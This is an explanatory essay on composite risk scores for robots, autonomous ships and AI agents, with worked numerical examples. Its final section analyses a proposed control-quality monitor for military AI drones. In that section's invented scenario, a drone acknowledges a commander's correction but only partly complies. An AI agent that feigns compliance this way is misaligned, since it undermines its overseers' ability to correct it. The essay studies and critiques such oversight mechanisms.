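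The index has two versions. A robot computes the planning version before it moves, using only distance and inertia because its speed is not yet settled. Kulić (2005), in *Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, adds a live version that also uses relative speed. Katranis and colleagues explain that the live version assesses risk at the closest point on each link of the arm. In *Real-time safety for human-robot interaction*, the live index influences the arm's movement once it exceeds a preset threshold.

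### Multiplying and adding

Kulić and Croft tried both adding and multiplying the factors in the planning version. The product is

danger = (I / I_max) × k × (1/D − 1/D_max)²

Here I is the arm's inertia in its current posture and I_max is the largest safe value. D is the distance from the person to the arm's centre of mass. Measuring from the centre of mass allows the robot's hand to touch the person while the heavy part of the arm stays farther away. The constant k sets the distance factor to 1 at the minimum permitted distance, and the factor is 0 beyond D_max.

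With Robot A's limits of 0.5 m and 3 m, k is 0.36. For a person 1 m away, the distance factor is 0.36 × (1 − 0.333)² = 0.16. At 1.5 m it is 0.04, whereas Robot A's straight line gave 0.6. The table compares the product with a plain average of the same two factors, for a hypothetical arm whose inertia when folded is 40% of its maximum.

| Situation | Distance factor | Inertia factor | Average | Product |
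|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstretched, nobody within 3 m | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Folded, person at 1 m | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Outstretched, person at 1 m | 0.16 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Folded, person at 0.5 m | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Outstretched, person at 0.5 m | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average is higher for an outstretched arm in an empty room than for a folded arm 1 m from a person. Folding the arm lowers the average by 0.30 wherever the person is, but it lowers the product by 0.60 at the minimum distance, by about 0.10 at 1 m, and not at all in an empty room. A robot that minimises the product therefore has a strong incentive to fold its arm near people and none elsewhere.

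Kulić and Croft compared adding risk terms with multiplying them in simulations of a three-link arm fetching an object from a person's hand. In the sum, the distance term grows very large near the minimum distance and outweighs the inertia term, so the arm reached the person in a posture with more inertia than it had with the product. They prefer the product in most cases, partly because a threshold is easier to choose on a scale where 1 marks the limit. They would still consider the sum for a large arm with few joints, which cannot reduce its inertia much by changing posture.

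A plain product of danger values has the same weakness as their geometric mean, because one factor at zero makes the whole score zero, as it would for Robot B. Multiplication still suits the danger index because its factors must occur together for an accident to happen. A heavy arm, for example, can't hit anyone if nobody is there. Multiplication suits plan deviation and an overdue review less well, because they are separate problems and either can matter without the other.

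Even for a single type of accident, the designer has to decide carefully what counts as zero. If the risk score were a product of factors and a stationary arm had a speed factor of 0, the score would be 0 while the arm rested against somebody's hand, even if it was about to move.

The planner then adds the danger value to distance from the goal and closeness to obstacles, and searches for a path with a low total, so progress towards the goal can offset danger. Kulić and Croft limit this by planning in two stages. In the three-link simulation, danger has a weight of 0.8 and the goal 0.2 until danger falls below a threshold. After that, danger has a weight of 0.1 and the goal 0.9.

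In a trial of the planner, 36 people sat facing a small laboratory arm and watched it make 12 movements. These covered two tasks at three speeds, each planned once with the danger criterion and once with a conventional method that only avoids obstacles and heads for the goal. People reported less anxiety and surprise with the danger criterion at medium and high speeds, but the choice of planner made no difference at low speed. Speed accounted for about 42% of the variation in the anxiety ratings and the planner for about 1%, yet the planning version of the index leaves speed out. The trial measured how people felt, so it cannot show whether a higher index means a greater chance of injury.

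### A laboratory robot's score, and the rules that protect it

*LabGuard* adds up a wider range of hazards. It describes a safety layer for simulated laboratory robots, which can cause harm by pouring the wrong liquid as well as by hitting something. With the hand-set weights from the first section, its risk score is

risk = 0.25 × speed + 0.25 × proximity + 0.30 × chemical hazard + 0.20 × uncertainty

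Suppose the robot is touching something it should not, so proximity is 1, but it is motionless, its beaker holds water and its sensors are working well. The other signals are then 0, and the score is only 0.25. As with Robot B, the good readings offset the dangerous one. With any threshold above 0.30, no single hazard could raise an alarm.

This matters less than it might because the score, which the paper calls "primarily diagnostic", mainly flags risky steps in a log. The robot's main protection comes from rule checks and an action filter. A language model produces the checks in advance from written laboratory rules. They block actions such as pouring hydrochloric acid into a container of bleach, which would release chlorine gas. The action filter steers the joints away from their limits and restricts their speed.

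The researchers compared the system's parts in a pouring task designed to go wrong, using a weak controller and 30 runs per configuration. Without a safety layer, the robot completed 10% of the runs and committed 2.8 violations per run. With the risk score alone, completion stayed at 10% and violations appear to have fallen only slightly, to 2.5. The action filter alone raised completion to 30% and cut violations to 0.9, and the full system completed 40% of the runs with 0.6 violations per run. A violation means breaking one of the compiled rules, so this measure favours a system that enforces those rules. But collisions also fell, from 1.9 per run without a safety layer to 0.5 with the full system.

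The average risk score was higher with the full safety system (0.08) than with no safety layer (0.04), even though the full system had about a fifth as many violations. Anyone using the average score to choose the safest configuration would have chosen the robot with no safety layer. One possible reason for the higher score is that the chemical term uses the live contents of the containers only when the chemical checks are on, so the two averages may not measure quite the same thing.

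The main safety result in *LabGuard* is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% of runs. This is evidence for the rule checks rather than the risk score, whose weights stayed the same throughout. Both figures come from robots with rule checks. When an untuned language model translated the rules, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of runs, compared with 34.2% for simple pattern matching. Training the model for the task lowered the rate to 28.7%, and constraining the form of its output and adding conventional code to recognise chemical names lowered it to 23.8%.

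### When a collision costs 25 points

A designer might try to fix a weighted sum by penalizing contact more heavily. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this in a score for judging whether a robot is ready for factory work. The robot attempts 68 simulated pick-and-place tasks and can earn 30 points for successful grasps, 20 for cycle time, 25 for avoiding collisions, 15 for difficult cases and 10 for how its success rate compares with a baseline. A single collision forfeits all 25 points for avoiding collisions.

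A robot that collides once in an otherwise perfect test can still score about 75. It gets full marks for grasping, because Kim awards all 30 points at a success rate of 92%, and it loses only a fraction of a point on the comparison with the baseline. Kim reports a score of 76 for a scripted controller that completed all 68 tasks, so a robot that hit something could finish one point behind it. (The published formula would give the scripted controller at least 80, so the formula and the reported scores do not quite match.)

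Collisions after the first do not affect this component. One model collided 66 times and another 8 times, and both scored 1. A fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, failed every task quickly and without hitting anything, and scored 49.

Kim bases approval on a separate test rather than on the score. To pass, a robot must meet five conditions at once, including zero collisions and a success rate of at least 92%.

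### Protective separation distance

Standards for robots that share a workspace with people can require a minimum distance instead of a score. ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, defines a protective separation distance. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the method. The robot must be able to stop before it reaches the person, even if the person keeps walking towards it. The required distance is

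S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In this example, an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 s. All three values are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot travels before it starts braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
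| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.5 m/s on average × 0.3 s = 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the sensor's field before detection | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.08 m |
| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.03 m |
| **S** | **Protective separation distance** | **1.20 m** |

The 1.6 m/s is the walking speed designers assume when the system does not measure the person's speed. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, it needs 0.15 s to brake, and the required distance falls to about 0.80 m.

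This formula is also a sum, but every term is a length, so it needs no weights. Better brakes can offset a faster arm, which is physically correct because both affect how far the arm travels. A cool motor or a recent review cannot shorten the distance because neither has a term in the formula. With the values in the table, Robot B would have had to stop well before it came within 0.5 m of a person.

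A robot cannot stay 1.2 m away from a person while handing them a tool. For tasks that involve contact, the standards instead limit the force and pressure of that contact.

### Distance and time to contact

More than half of the 1.20 m comes from assuming that the person might walk straight at the robot. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and Alenyà argue in *Time to Contact for Robot Safety Stop in Close Collaborative Tasks* that rules based on separation miss the real dynamics between person and robot and tend to be too conservative for close work. They instead explore time to contact, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. For a person 1 m away, time to contact is 1 s at a closing speed of 1 m/s and 10 s at 0.1 m/s.

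The two approaches are closely related. A simplified separation rule limits the robot's speed to the gap divided by its stopping time. This is the same as requiring the time to contact to be at least as long as the stopping time.

*TRACE* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure, time-to-human, for a simulated robot that follows a particular person. It is the distance to the person divided by the robot's forward speed. The paper uses it to examine the effects of a live risk score, also called TRACE. A small neural network computes this score, which ranges from 0 to 1, from 84 inputs, such as the person's position in the image and how clearly they stand out from other people. When the score reaches 0.868, the system cuts the robot's forward speed to a quarter.

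In scenes with similar-looking people nearby, this happened on 1.6% of steps, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 13.78% to 9.83%. When Lyu and colleagues calibrated the score against recorded collisions, the threshold of 0.868 corresponded to a risk of about 11%.

When the system slowed the robot, the median distance to a person was 0.86 m, compared with 1.54 m at other times. But the median time-to-human was longer, at 11.7 s compared with 8.6 s, which would suggest less danger. The time was probably longer because Lyu and colleagues used the robot's speed after it had been slowed, and cutting the speed to a quarter makes the time four times as long. The shortest tenth of times were still no more than 1.28 s when the system intervened, compared with 3.32 s at other times.

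A live score based on this measure could end its own intervention too early. Once the robot slowed, the score would improve, so the system would lift the restriction and the robot would speed up again. The designer could avoid this by calculating the score from the speed the robot was about to drive at before the system intervened.

Time-to-human also ignores the person's movement and the robot's direction. It is undefined for a stationary robot, even if somebody is running towards it, and it is the same whether a robot is approaching or backing away at a given speed. Relative speed, which Kulić includes in the live danger index, accounts for both.

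Distance alone was a poor guide to when this robot should slow down. Lyu and colleagues replaced the network with a rule that slowed the robot when the person seemed to be in the nearest distance band, and tuned the rule to act about as often as the network had. The collision rate fell by 0.68 percentage points, which is within the noise of the test. With the network, it fell by 3.28 points in a similar comparison. Slowing the robot at random moments, or 37 steps late, also made almost no difference. Slowing it all the time reduced collisions to 6% of runs, but its success rate fell from 43.5% to 6.5%. A robot that follows a person is normally close to them, so a useful score needs other information too.

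The benefit depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.85 the collision rate was 12.97% and at 0.88 it was 12.09%, so more than half of the improvement disappears on either side of 0.868. The team had chosen that value using runs from the same set of test episodes, so it may partly fit those episodes. When they repeated the comparison at 0.868 with both versions running at the same time, the collision rate still fell by 3.77 percentage points.

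### Hazards the robot cannot see

Any measure of proximity depends on locating the hazard. In the main TRACE experiments, the simulator supplied the outlines and identities of the people without error. Lyu and colleagues then substituted an ordinary image detector and retrained the network. In a first test, collisions still appeared to fall by about one point. When they repeated the test with both versions running at the same time, the fall was only 0.22 points. Two identical versions without the risk score differed by 0.29 points, so the benefit was no longer measurable.

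A system can also miss a hazard because it lacks a suitable check. *LabGuard* reports a test on 70 scripted unsafe situations, 16 of which needed types of check that the system didn't have, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat. The system missed all 16 even with correct translations of the rules. With its own translations, it caught 41 of the 70.

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) computes a robot's risk score from the written description of its task alone. The score weights the estimated probability that the action is unsafe at 0.6, and two measures of how the model spreads its probabilities at 0.2 each. An instruction to put a knife on a tray would get the same score whether the tray was empty or somebody's hand was on it. In a test on everyday descriptions of right and wrong conduct, the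 underlying classifier missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases, or about a third. The score is meant to complement controllers that use sensors, and using it without them would be unsafe.

In a score like Robot A's, an undetected person and an empty aisle both give a hazard value of 0. The uncertainty signal in *LabGuard* could help, but even a complete loss of sensing would add only 0.20 to the score. The separation formula is stricter, because an extra 10 cm of possible error in the person's position adds 10 cm to the required distance.

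A margin for measurement error does not cover a person the sensors miss, such as somebody behind a shelf. A cautious designer could treat every hidden area as occupied and measure the distance to its edge. The robot would then slow down at each blind corner, though usually nobody would be there, and a composite score that used the same distance would raise its hazard signal each time. The designer would have to let the robot slow down at corners without alerting a supervisor, who would otherwise get frequent alerts about empty aisles.

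## Autonomous ships: a probability network in place of weights

In a weighted sum, a failing engine adds the same amount to a ship's risk score whether the ship is in open water or 100 m from rocks. A Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, can assign the two cases different risks. Ingrid Utne, Asgeir Sørensen and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) use such networks for what they call supervisory risk control, in which the ship estimates its own risk as it sails and uses that estimate to adjust its route, speed or machinery.

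### From unsafe commands to a network

Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020), in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, begin with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method proposed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts use STPA to identify commands that could be unsafe even when every component works as designed, whereas older methods mostly deal with components that might break. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give one too early or too late, or apply one for too long or too short a time. STPA is qualitative, as Gregorian and Yoo (2021) explain in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, so it lists what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely each problem is.

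The case study concerns an uncrewed ship with a supervisor on shore. The ship follows a planned route and updates it to avoid obstacles. Utne and colleagues find four ways the route update command could be unsafe. They work out seven scenarios for the first, in which the new route leads too close to an obstacle. In one, the ship misclassifies an iceberg as a cargo vessel and plans its route as if the iceberg will move out of the way. In another, the new route includes a turn too sharp for the ship to make.

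Each scenario then becomes a node in the network, and its causes become nodes with arrows pointing to it. The causes include traffic density, visibility, the ship's speed, and the condition of its propulsion and steering. Some of these can be measured during the voyage, while others have to be estimated from past data or expert judgement.

The arrows show what each cause directly affects. Misclassifying the iceberg matters only because it worsens the ship's prediction of how the iceberg will move, so the arrow runs to the prediction node rather than directly to the unsafe command. Traffic density has arrows to three nodes, because heavy traffic makes other vessels harder to predict and easier to miss, and leaves the ship fewer escape routes. A weighted sum that included these three effects as separate signals could count the same traffic three times.

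The network covers hazard proximity, and its node for propulsion and steering covers part of actuator stress. One node also rates how well the ship follows its trajectory, which is close to plan deviation. The network doesn't measure how long ago a person last checked the ship or how ready the supervisor is to take over. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, studied five factors that might affect remote supervisors in simulated interventions, including their skills. A designer would have to add nodes for such factors before the network could distinguish a ready supervisor from an unprepared one.

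### Two signals that interact

Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. A hypothetical three-node network shows how this works. The ship's position (open water or near shore) and its propulsion (working or failing) both point to a third node, grounding within the next ten minutes. The probabilities of grounding are invented:

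| | Propulsion working | Propulsion failing |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Near shore | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Being near the shore adds 0.009 to the probability when the propulsion works and 0.39 when it is failing. A sum that matched the first three entries would give 0.001 + 0.009 + 0.009 = 0.019 for the fourth, about a twentieth of the correct value. Each problem on its own raises the risk tenfold, so multiplying would give 0.10, which is closer but still too low.

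The ship usually doesn't know for certain whether its propulsion is about to fail. Suppose that the chance is normally 2% in any ten-minute period. Near the shore, the probability of grounding is then

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.018

Now an engine temperature alarm sounds. This alarm precedes 90% of failures, but it also sounds in 5% of the periods without one. (In a full network the alarm would be a fourth node.) Bayes' rule gives the new probability of failure:

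(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 0.27

Putting 0.27 in place of 0.02 updates the risk of grounding:

| | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.0012 | 0.0034 |
| Near shore | 0.018 | 0.115 |

The alarm adds about 0.002 in open water and 0.097 near the shore, over forty times as much, so no fixed weight for the alarm can produce both increases.

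A designer who needs only a yes-or-no warning can often use a sum, with weights chosen so that neither problem crosses the threshold alone but both together do. This doesn't work when a signal raises risk in some conditions and lowers it in others. Slowing down usually makes a collision less likely, but a ship that goes too slowly in a strong crosswind can become unable to steer and drift onto rocks. Speed would therefore need a positive weight on a calm day and a negative one in a gale.

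The disadvantage of the tables is their size. In Utne and colleagues' network, five nodes point to the unsafe route update. Four of them have three states and one has two, so somebody has to supply a probability for each of 162 combinations of states, whereas a weighted sum would need five weights. Utne and colleagues specify the states but leave the probabilities for later work.

### From a probability to a change of course

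Thomas Johansen's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), observes that existing ship control systems are very good at saving fuel and money but often cannot assess safety. Its main result is a Supervisory Risk Controller, which combines a risk model with measurements from the ship to weigh both safety and efficiency.

One method Utne and colleagues suggest is to give each option a cost that includes its risk, and choose the option with the lowest total. Suppose that a grounding costs 100 units and that a detour through open water costs 2 units in fuel and delay. Before the alarm, the probability of grounding on the route near the shore is 0.018, so that route costs 100 × 0.018 = 1.8. The detour costs 2 + 0.1 for its own risk, or 2.1, so the ship stays on its route. After the alarm, the costs are 11.5 and 2.3, so the ship takes the detour.

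The controller could compare a lower speed or a second running engine in the same way. In the case study, the ship's guidance system also selects operating modes for steering, propulsion and power. The supervisor can order a fallback, such as circling the nearest waypoint or holding position with the thrusters. Utne and colleagues concede that defining the costs is a major challenge. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) describes how to turn a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical optimisation problem of this kind.

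A designer can also limit the risk instead of putting a price on it. *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* describes an underwater vehicle for use beneath ice that maximizes the value of its mission while keeping its predicted risk under a limit. Bremnes tested it in simulation. With a limit of 0.05, the ship in the example would leave the shore whenever the alarm sounded, however expensive the detour.

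Both methods can be sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. If the 0.40 in the first table were 0.60, the route near the shore would cost 2.2 even before the alarm, slightly more than the detour, and the ship would take the detour on every voyage. The decision after the alarm is much more robust, since the ship turns away for any value above about 0.06. A designer could use this check to find which entries in a large table most need research.

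### A simulated harbour entry

In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) connect a network of this type to a route planner. The planner builds a tree of possible course segments. At one to three points along each segment, it uses the network to estimate how likely a collision or grounding would be, and how bad, if the ship passed that point on that heading at the predicted time.

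The live readings include the depth, the distance to shore, the amount of traffic, and whether the ship is on course to run aground. For other vessels, the planner calculates how close they will come to the ship, when they will be closest, and their speed relative to it. An earlier planner from the same group, in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026), gave its network only five readings.

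For each type of accident, the network returns a probability for each of five levels of severity. Gezer and colleagues assign these levels the numbers 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, take the average, and divide by 256. Suppose that a grounding has a 15% chance of marginal damage, 10% of moderate, 4% of critical and 1% of catastrophic. Its index is

(0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.04 × 64 + 0.01 × 256) / 256 = 0.029

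The planner combines the values for the two accidents with the product rule from the first section, which is one minus the product of (1 − value). With a collision index of 0.05, the total is 1 − 0.971 × 0.95 = 0.077. Gezer and colleagues point out that this rule treats the two accidents as independent, although the network links them through common causes.

The index then affects the choice of route in two ways. The planner rejects any segment where the index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, even if the rest of the segment is safe. Among the remaining routes, it looks for the one with the lowest total cost. Apart from a penalty for turning, the cost of each metre is 0.1 + 90 × index, so risk dominates the choice except where it is almost zero. At an index of 0.05, for example, 100 m of water has a cost of 460, the same as 4.6 km of water with no risk.

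The limit of 0.15 is weaker than it looks because it applies to the composite, not to each kind of harm. Moderate damage includes a damaged hull or rudder and minor injuries. If a grounding were certain to cause moderate damage and nothing worse, its index would be only 16/256 = 0.06. Even if a moderate collision were certain as well, the total would be 0.12 and the planner would accept the route. If the only harmful outcome were a catastrophe, such as loss of life, the limit would allow a probability of up to 15%. A real network would rarely assign so much probability to one level of severity, and these probabilities are not accident frequencies, but the limit still lets a low risk of one harm offset a considerable risk of another. The planner's only hard limit on the hazard is depth. It removes all water shallower than 6 m from the map before it starts to search.

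The network also loses detail when it sorts readings into states. Depth has five equal states covering 0 to 200 m, so a ship in 7 m of water and a ship in 39 m are both in the shallowest state, which extends down to 40 m. The network can distinguish them only by the distance to shore, which is divided into steps of 30 m, and by a yes-or-no check of the path ahead.

### Where the probabilities came from

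Gezer and colleagues used a formula to generate their tables from a weight for each arrow and a variance for each node, rather than filling in each entry individually. They chose the weights and variances themselves and did not calibrate the network against accident data. They recommend a more systematic survey of experts, and they caution that the probabilities are useful for comparing places but are not accident rates for the area.

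This method saves a lot of work, but it brings back the weights that the network was supposed to replace. If the formula takes a weighted average, much of the interaction in the three-node example could disappear, because proximity and engine failure would again raise the result more or less separately. A formula based on the lower of the two danger levels would preserve more of the interaction, since both would have to be high for the result to be high. Whether a Bayesian network captures an interaction therefore depends on how its designers filled in the tables.

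The harbour study provides little evidence about safety. Gezer and colleagues simulated a ship with the dimensions of NTNU's 36-metre research vessel Gunnerus entering Kristiansund, on Norway's west coast. The ship moved at a constant 3 m/s, and the other vessels kept their course and speed. Three successive plans show the route shifting as another vessel crosses the area. The study mainly measured computing time. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, so the planner could build a tree of about 1,640 points in the 16.7 seconds before it needed a new plan. The researchers did not count collisions or compare the routes with those of a planner without the network. They also warn that the planner ignores the international rules for preventing collisions, so it may pass another vessel on the forbidden side.

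*Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues, 2023) compares a controller's behaviour with data from a conventional crewed ship on two coastal routes. The controller uses an electronic chart and a Bayesian network derived from STPA. It chose similar speeds and manoeuvres to the crewed ship, which Johansen and colleagues consider promising. This is reasonable evidence that the controller is neither far too timid nor reckless on an ordinary voyage, but two routes are too few to show whether it would prevent a rare accident. Similarity to a crew is also an imperfect standard if the controller is meant to be safer than one.

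A student thesis at NTNU, *Online risk modeling for autonomous ships with experimental results*, tested a risk model in computer simulation, then with real control hardware, and then on a model ship. It concludes that the risk model made the right decisions for the situation. The ship experiments are useful evidence that such a network can run on a moving vessel, though someone still had to judge which decisions were right.

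None of this work shows how much the results depend on the tables. Utne and colleagues performed no sensitivity analysis or validation, because they aimed to show how to build a network from STPA. Gezer and colleagues tested how the planner's settings affect its computing time, but not how different probabilities would change the route. They cite a 2025 study by Kristensen and colleagues, which found that changing how a ship measures risk changes its decisions. Changing the probabilities could well have the same effect.

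The network's probabilities don't have to be exact to be useful to a supervisor. The planner's tree stores the network's full output for the end of each course segment, so a supervisor can see whether collision or grounding produced a high score there and which conditions contributed. A supervisor on shore who gets an alarm for one of many ships could use this to decide what to check first. The supervisor is likely to remain important, since *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* found that human operators are more than a backup for safety.

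### CENTRY: inferring hidden risks

The ship networks rely on experts to decide what causes what. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes an AI system monitor that learns much of this from the system's behaviour. The monitor estimates three hidden risk states, one each for the system's data, hardware and model.

CENTRY predicts the AI system's next interaction with its environment, measures how far off the prediction was, and infers which of the three hidden states might explain the difference. It then updates its own model and predicts again. A separate, faster-changing state accounts for ordinary variation, so a single odd output need not count as a lasting problem. If the estimated risk of a component changes, CENTRY can change how the system uses that component.

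Suppose an accounting agent starts producing wrong totals. Corrupted data, a faulty memory chip or a bad model update could each be the cause. If all three explain the errors equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the diagnosis depends entirely on the assessors' initial ratings of the components. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not uniquely identify the effects of each component.

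In Banerjee and Raju's method, overall risk is approximately the sum of the risks from data, hardware and model. The sum has no separate term for risks that arise from a combination of these, such as poor data that may be harmless until a new model relies on it. Banerjee and Raju assign such joint risks to the three components through their rating and calibration procedure, and note that a designer could add interaction terms.

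They also prove several guarantees, each under its own stated assumptions:

| Subject | What the guarantees cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping risk within a budget, over a fixed period and in the long run |
| Learning | How far the monitor's choices fall short of the best ones, and whether learning settles down |
| Inference | Whether the component ratings approach the correct values and can be told apart |
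| Operation | Detection delay, false alarms, containment and computing cost |

The third row is consistent with the accounting example because the assumptions can rule out cases in which two causes look identical. An operator would need to check that the assumptions hold for their system before relying on these results. Banerjee and Raju demonstrate the method with an illustrative example, which can show how the parts fit together but not how often the assumptions hold in practice.

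CENTRY does not observe harm directly, and a surprising action is not always dangerous. An agent that made the same harmful mistake every day would become less surprising even though the harm continued. To keep treating the mistake as a risk, the monitor would then have to rely on its initial ratings or on records that link behaviour to known causes.

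## A proposal for military drones: the lowest signal sets the score

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Control Quality Score for military AI agents, which rates how much control a human commander still has over them. The scores in the earlier sections instead estimate how close a machine is to breaking down or doing harm. Sahoo considers drones that interpret orders in ordinary language, make their own plans and form beliefs from their sensor data. Such a drone can acknowledge an order without changing its behavior much.

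The score runs from 0 to 1, and a high value is good, the reverse of Robot A's score. It includes time since human review. Part of one measure is similar to plan deviation, because it checks whether each drone is following its last confirmed orders. The score does not include hazard proximity or actuator stress.

### Six measures and a minimum

| Measure | How Sahoo calculates it | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
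| Interpretation | 1 minus the average difference between the intended meaning of a set of instructions and the agent's reading of them | 0.7 |
| Correction | Change in behaviour after a correction, as a share of the change the operator wanted, divided by a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, divided by a maximum gap | 0.6 |
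| Irreversibility | Unspent share of a budget for actions that nobody can undo | 0.3 |
| Freshness | 1 minus the time since the last checkpoint, divided by a maximum interval | 0.5 |
| Coherence | Share of the drones that respond correctly to test commands and follow their last orders | 0.7 |

Each action takes between 0 (reading a database) and 1 (transmitting a weapons release authorisation) from the irreversibility budget. The test commands are small corrections, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, that the drone cannot distinguish from routine orders.

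The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six values, because Sahoo considers control only as strong as its weakest dimension. The score then determines what the drones may do:

| Score | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More checkpoints and test commands |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only, budget frozen, compulsory checkpoint |
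| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Self-preservation only, with human approval for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

Software outside the agent's own planning enforces these restrictions, so the agent cannot reason its way around them.

### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates how the score is supposed to work with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. The numbers don't come from an experiment or simulation, so they are not evidence that the score works.

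| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Irreversibility | Freshness | Coherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 45 | | | | | | | 0.86 |

At minute 23, an adversary feeds the drones false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing, and three of them accept it as valid. The score drops to the "elevated" level. At minute 28, the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions. At minute 33, the commander resets the third drone's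 beliefs about the target and flags the false source. After a scheduled checkpoint at minute 45, the score is back to normal.

### Checking the scenario against its formulas

A minimum reflects only the lowest measure, so it can't capture the compound effect of two measures getting worse together, although Sahoo writes that it did. With belief at 0.58, the score at minute 28 would be 0.58 whether correction was 0.67 or 1.00. The score fell to 0.58 because belief did, though Sahoo attributes the fall to the drone's half-obeyed order.

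The correction values at minutes 0 and 33 fit a target of 1.0, but the value at minute 28 fits a target of 0.6, since 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. With a target of 1.0 throughout, the half-obeyed order would have reduced correction to 0.40. This would have set the score and put it on the edge of minimal autonomy. Coherence should also have dropped to 7/8, or 0.875, while one of the eight drones was ignoring its orders.

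The recovery at minute 45 has a different problem. Each drone starts with an irreversibility budget of 5.0, so a value of 0.71 means it has spent 1.45. That total can't fall, and the score can reach 0.86 only if the total is no more than 0.70. Sahoo's framework allows the commander to top up the budget, but the scenario doesn't mention a top-up. Without one, the score could not rise above 0.71, and the drones would stay under elevated monitoring for the rest of the mission.

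Using the minimum also means that a commander who grants a drone a budget of 5.0 has in effect granted about 2.0. Once the drone has spent 2.0, this measure is at 0.6, and any further spending freezes the budget. Sahoo separately requires a drone to pause and ask for authorisation when the whole budget is gone, but that rule would hardly ever apply. The dashboard's alert for this measure, at 0.3, would come after the drone had lost nearly all its autonomy.

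The freshness values are also inconsistent with each other. The mission has a checkpoint every 15 minutes. If the drones met them all, the time since the last checkpoint was 8 minutes at minute 23, 13 at minute 28 and 3 at minute 33. The freshness values at those times, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.90, then imply maximum intervals of about 53, 65 and 30 minutes. An extra checkpoint near minute 28 could explain the 0.90, but with a maximum of 53 minutes, the value at minute 28 should have been 0.76, not 0.80.

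These may be slips in an illustration, but they involve the constants that matter most. A minimum has no weights, so the target, the budget and the maximum interval determine how much each signal counts. Sahoo's formulas treat using up 40% of the maximum interval as being as serious as using up 40% of the irreversibility budget, and doubling the interval would halve the effect of elapsed time.

### For and against a minimum

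The argument for a minimum is that it allows no compensation. The table applies two other rules to Sahoo's six values.

| Minute | Minimum | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 23 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 28 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 33 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

If the score were an average, the formation would still have been at the normal level after the adversary had deceived three drones, because the five good measures would have offset the bad one. The product of the six measures reflects compounding, halving between minutes 23 and 28 while the minimum falls by less than a tenth. But it would need its own cut-offs, since six healthy readings of 0.9 multiply to 0.53.

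A drawback of using the minimum is that one noisy sensor can determine the score. If each of the six measures falsely reads below 0.6 for 2% of the time, independently of the others, the score is below 0.6 for 1 − 0.98⁶ = 11% of the time, and each false reading restricts the whole formation. Noise also lowers the score when nothing is wrong. If all six true values are 0.85 and the readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest reading averages about 0.79, which is already in the elevated band.

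Filtering out single bad readings would help with brief errors, but a stuck sensor is harder to handle. If the belief measure stuck at 0.58, freshness could fall from 1.0 to 0.6 without changing the score. The commander would have to notice the drop on the dashboard, which shows the six measures separately.

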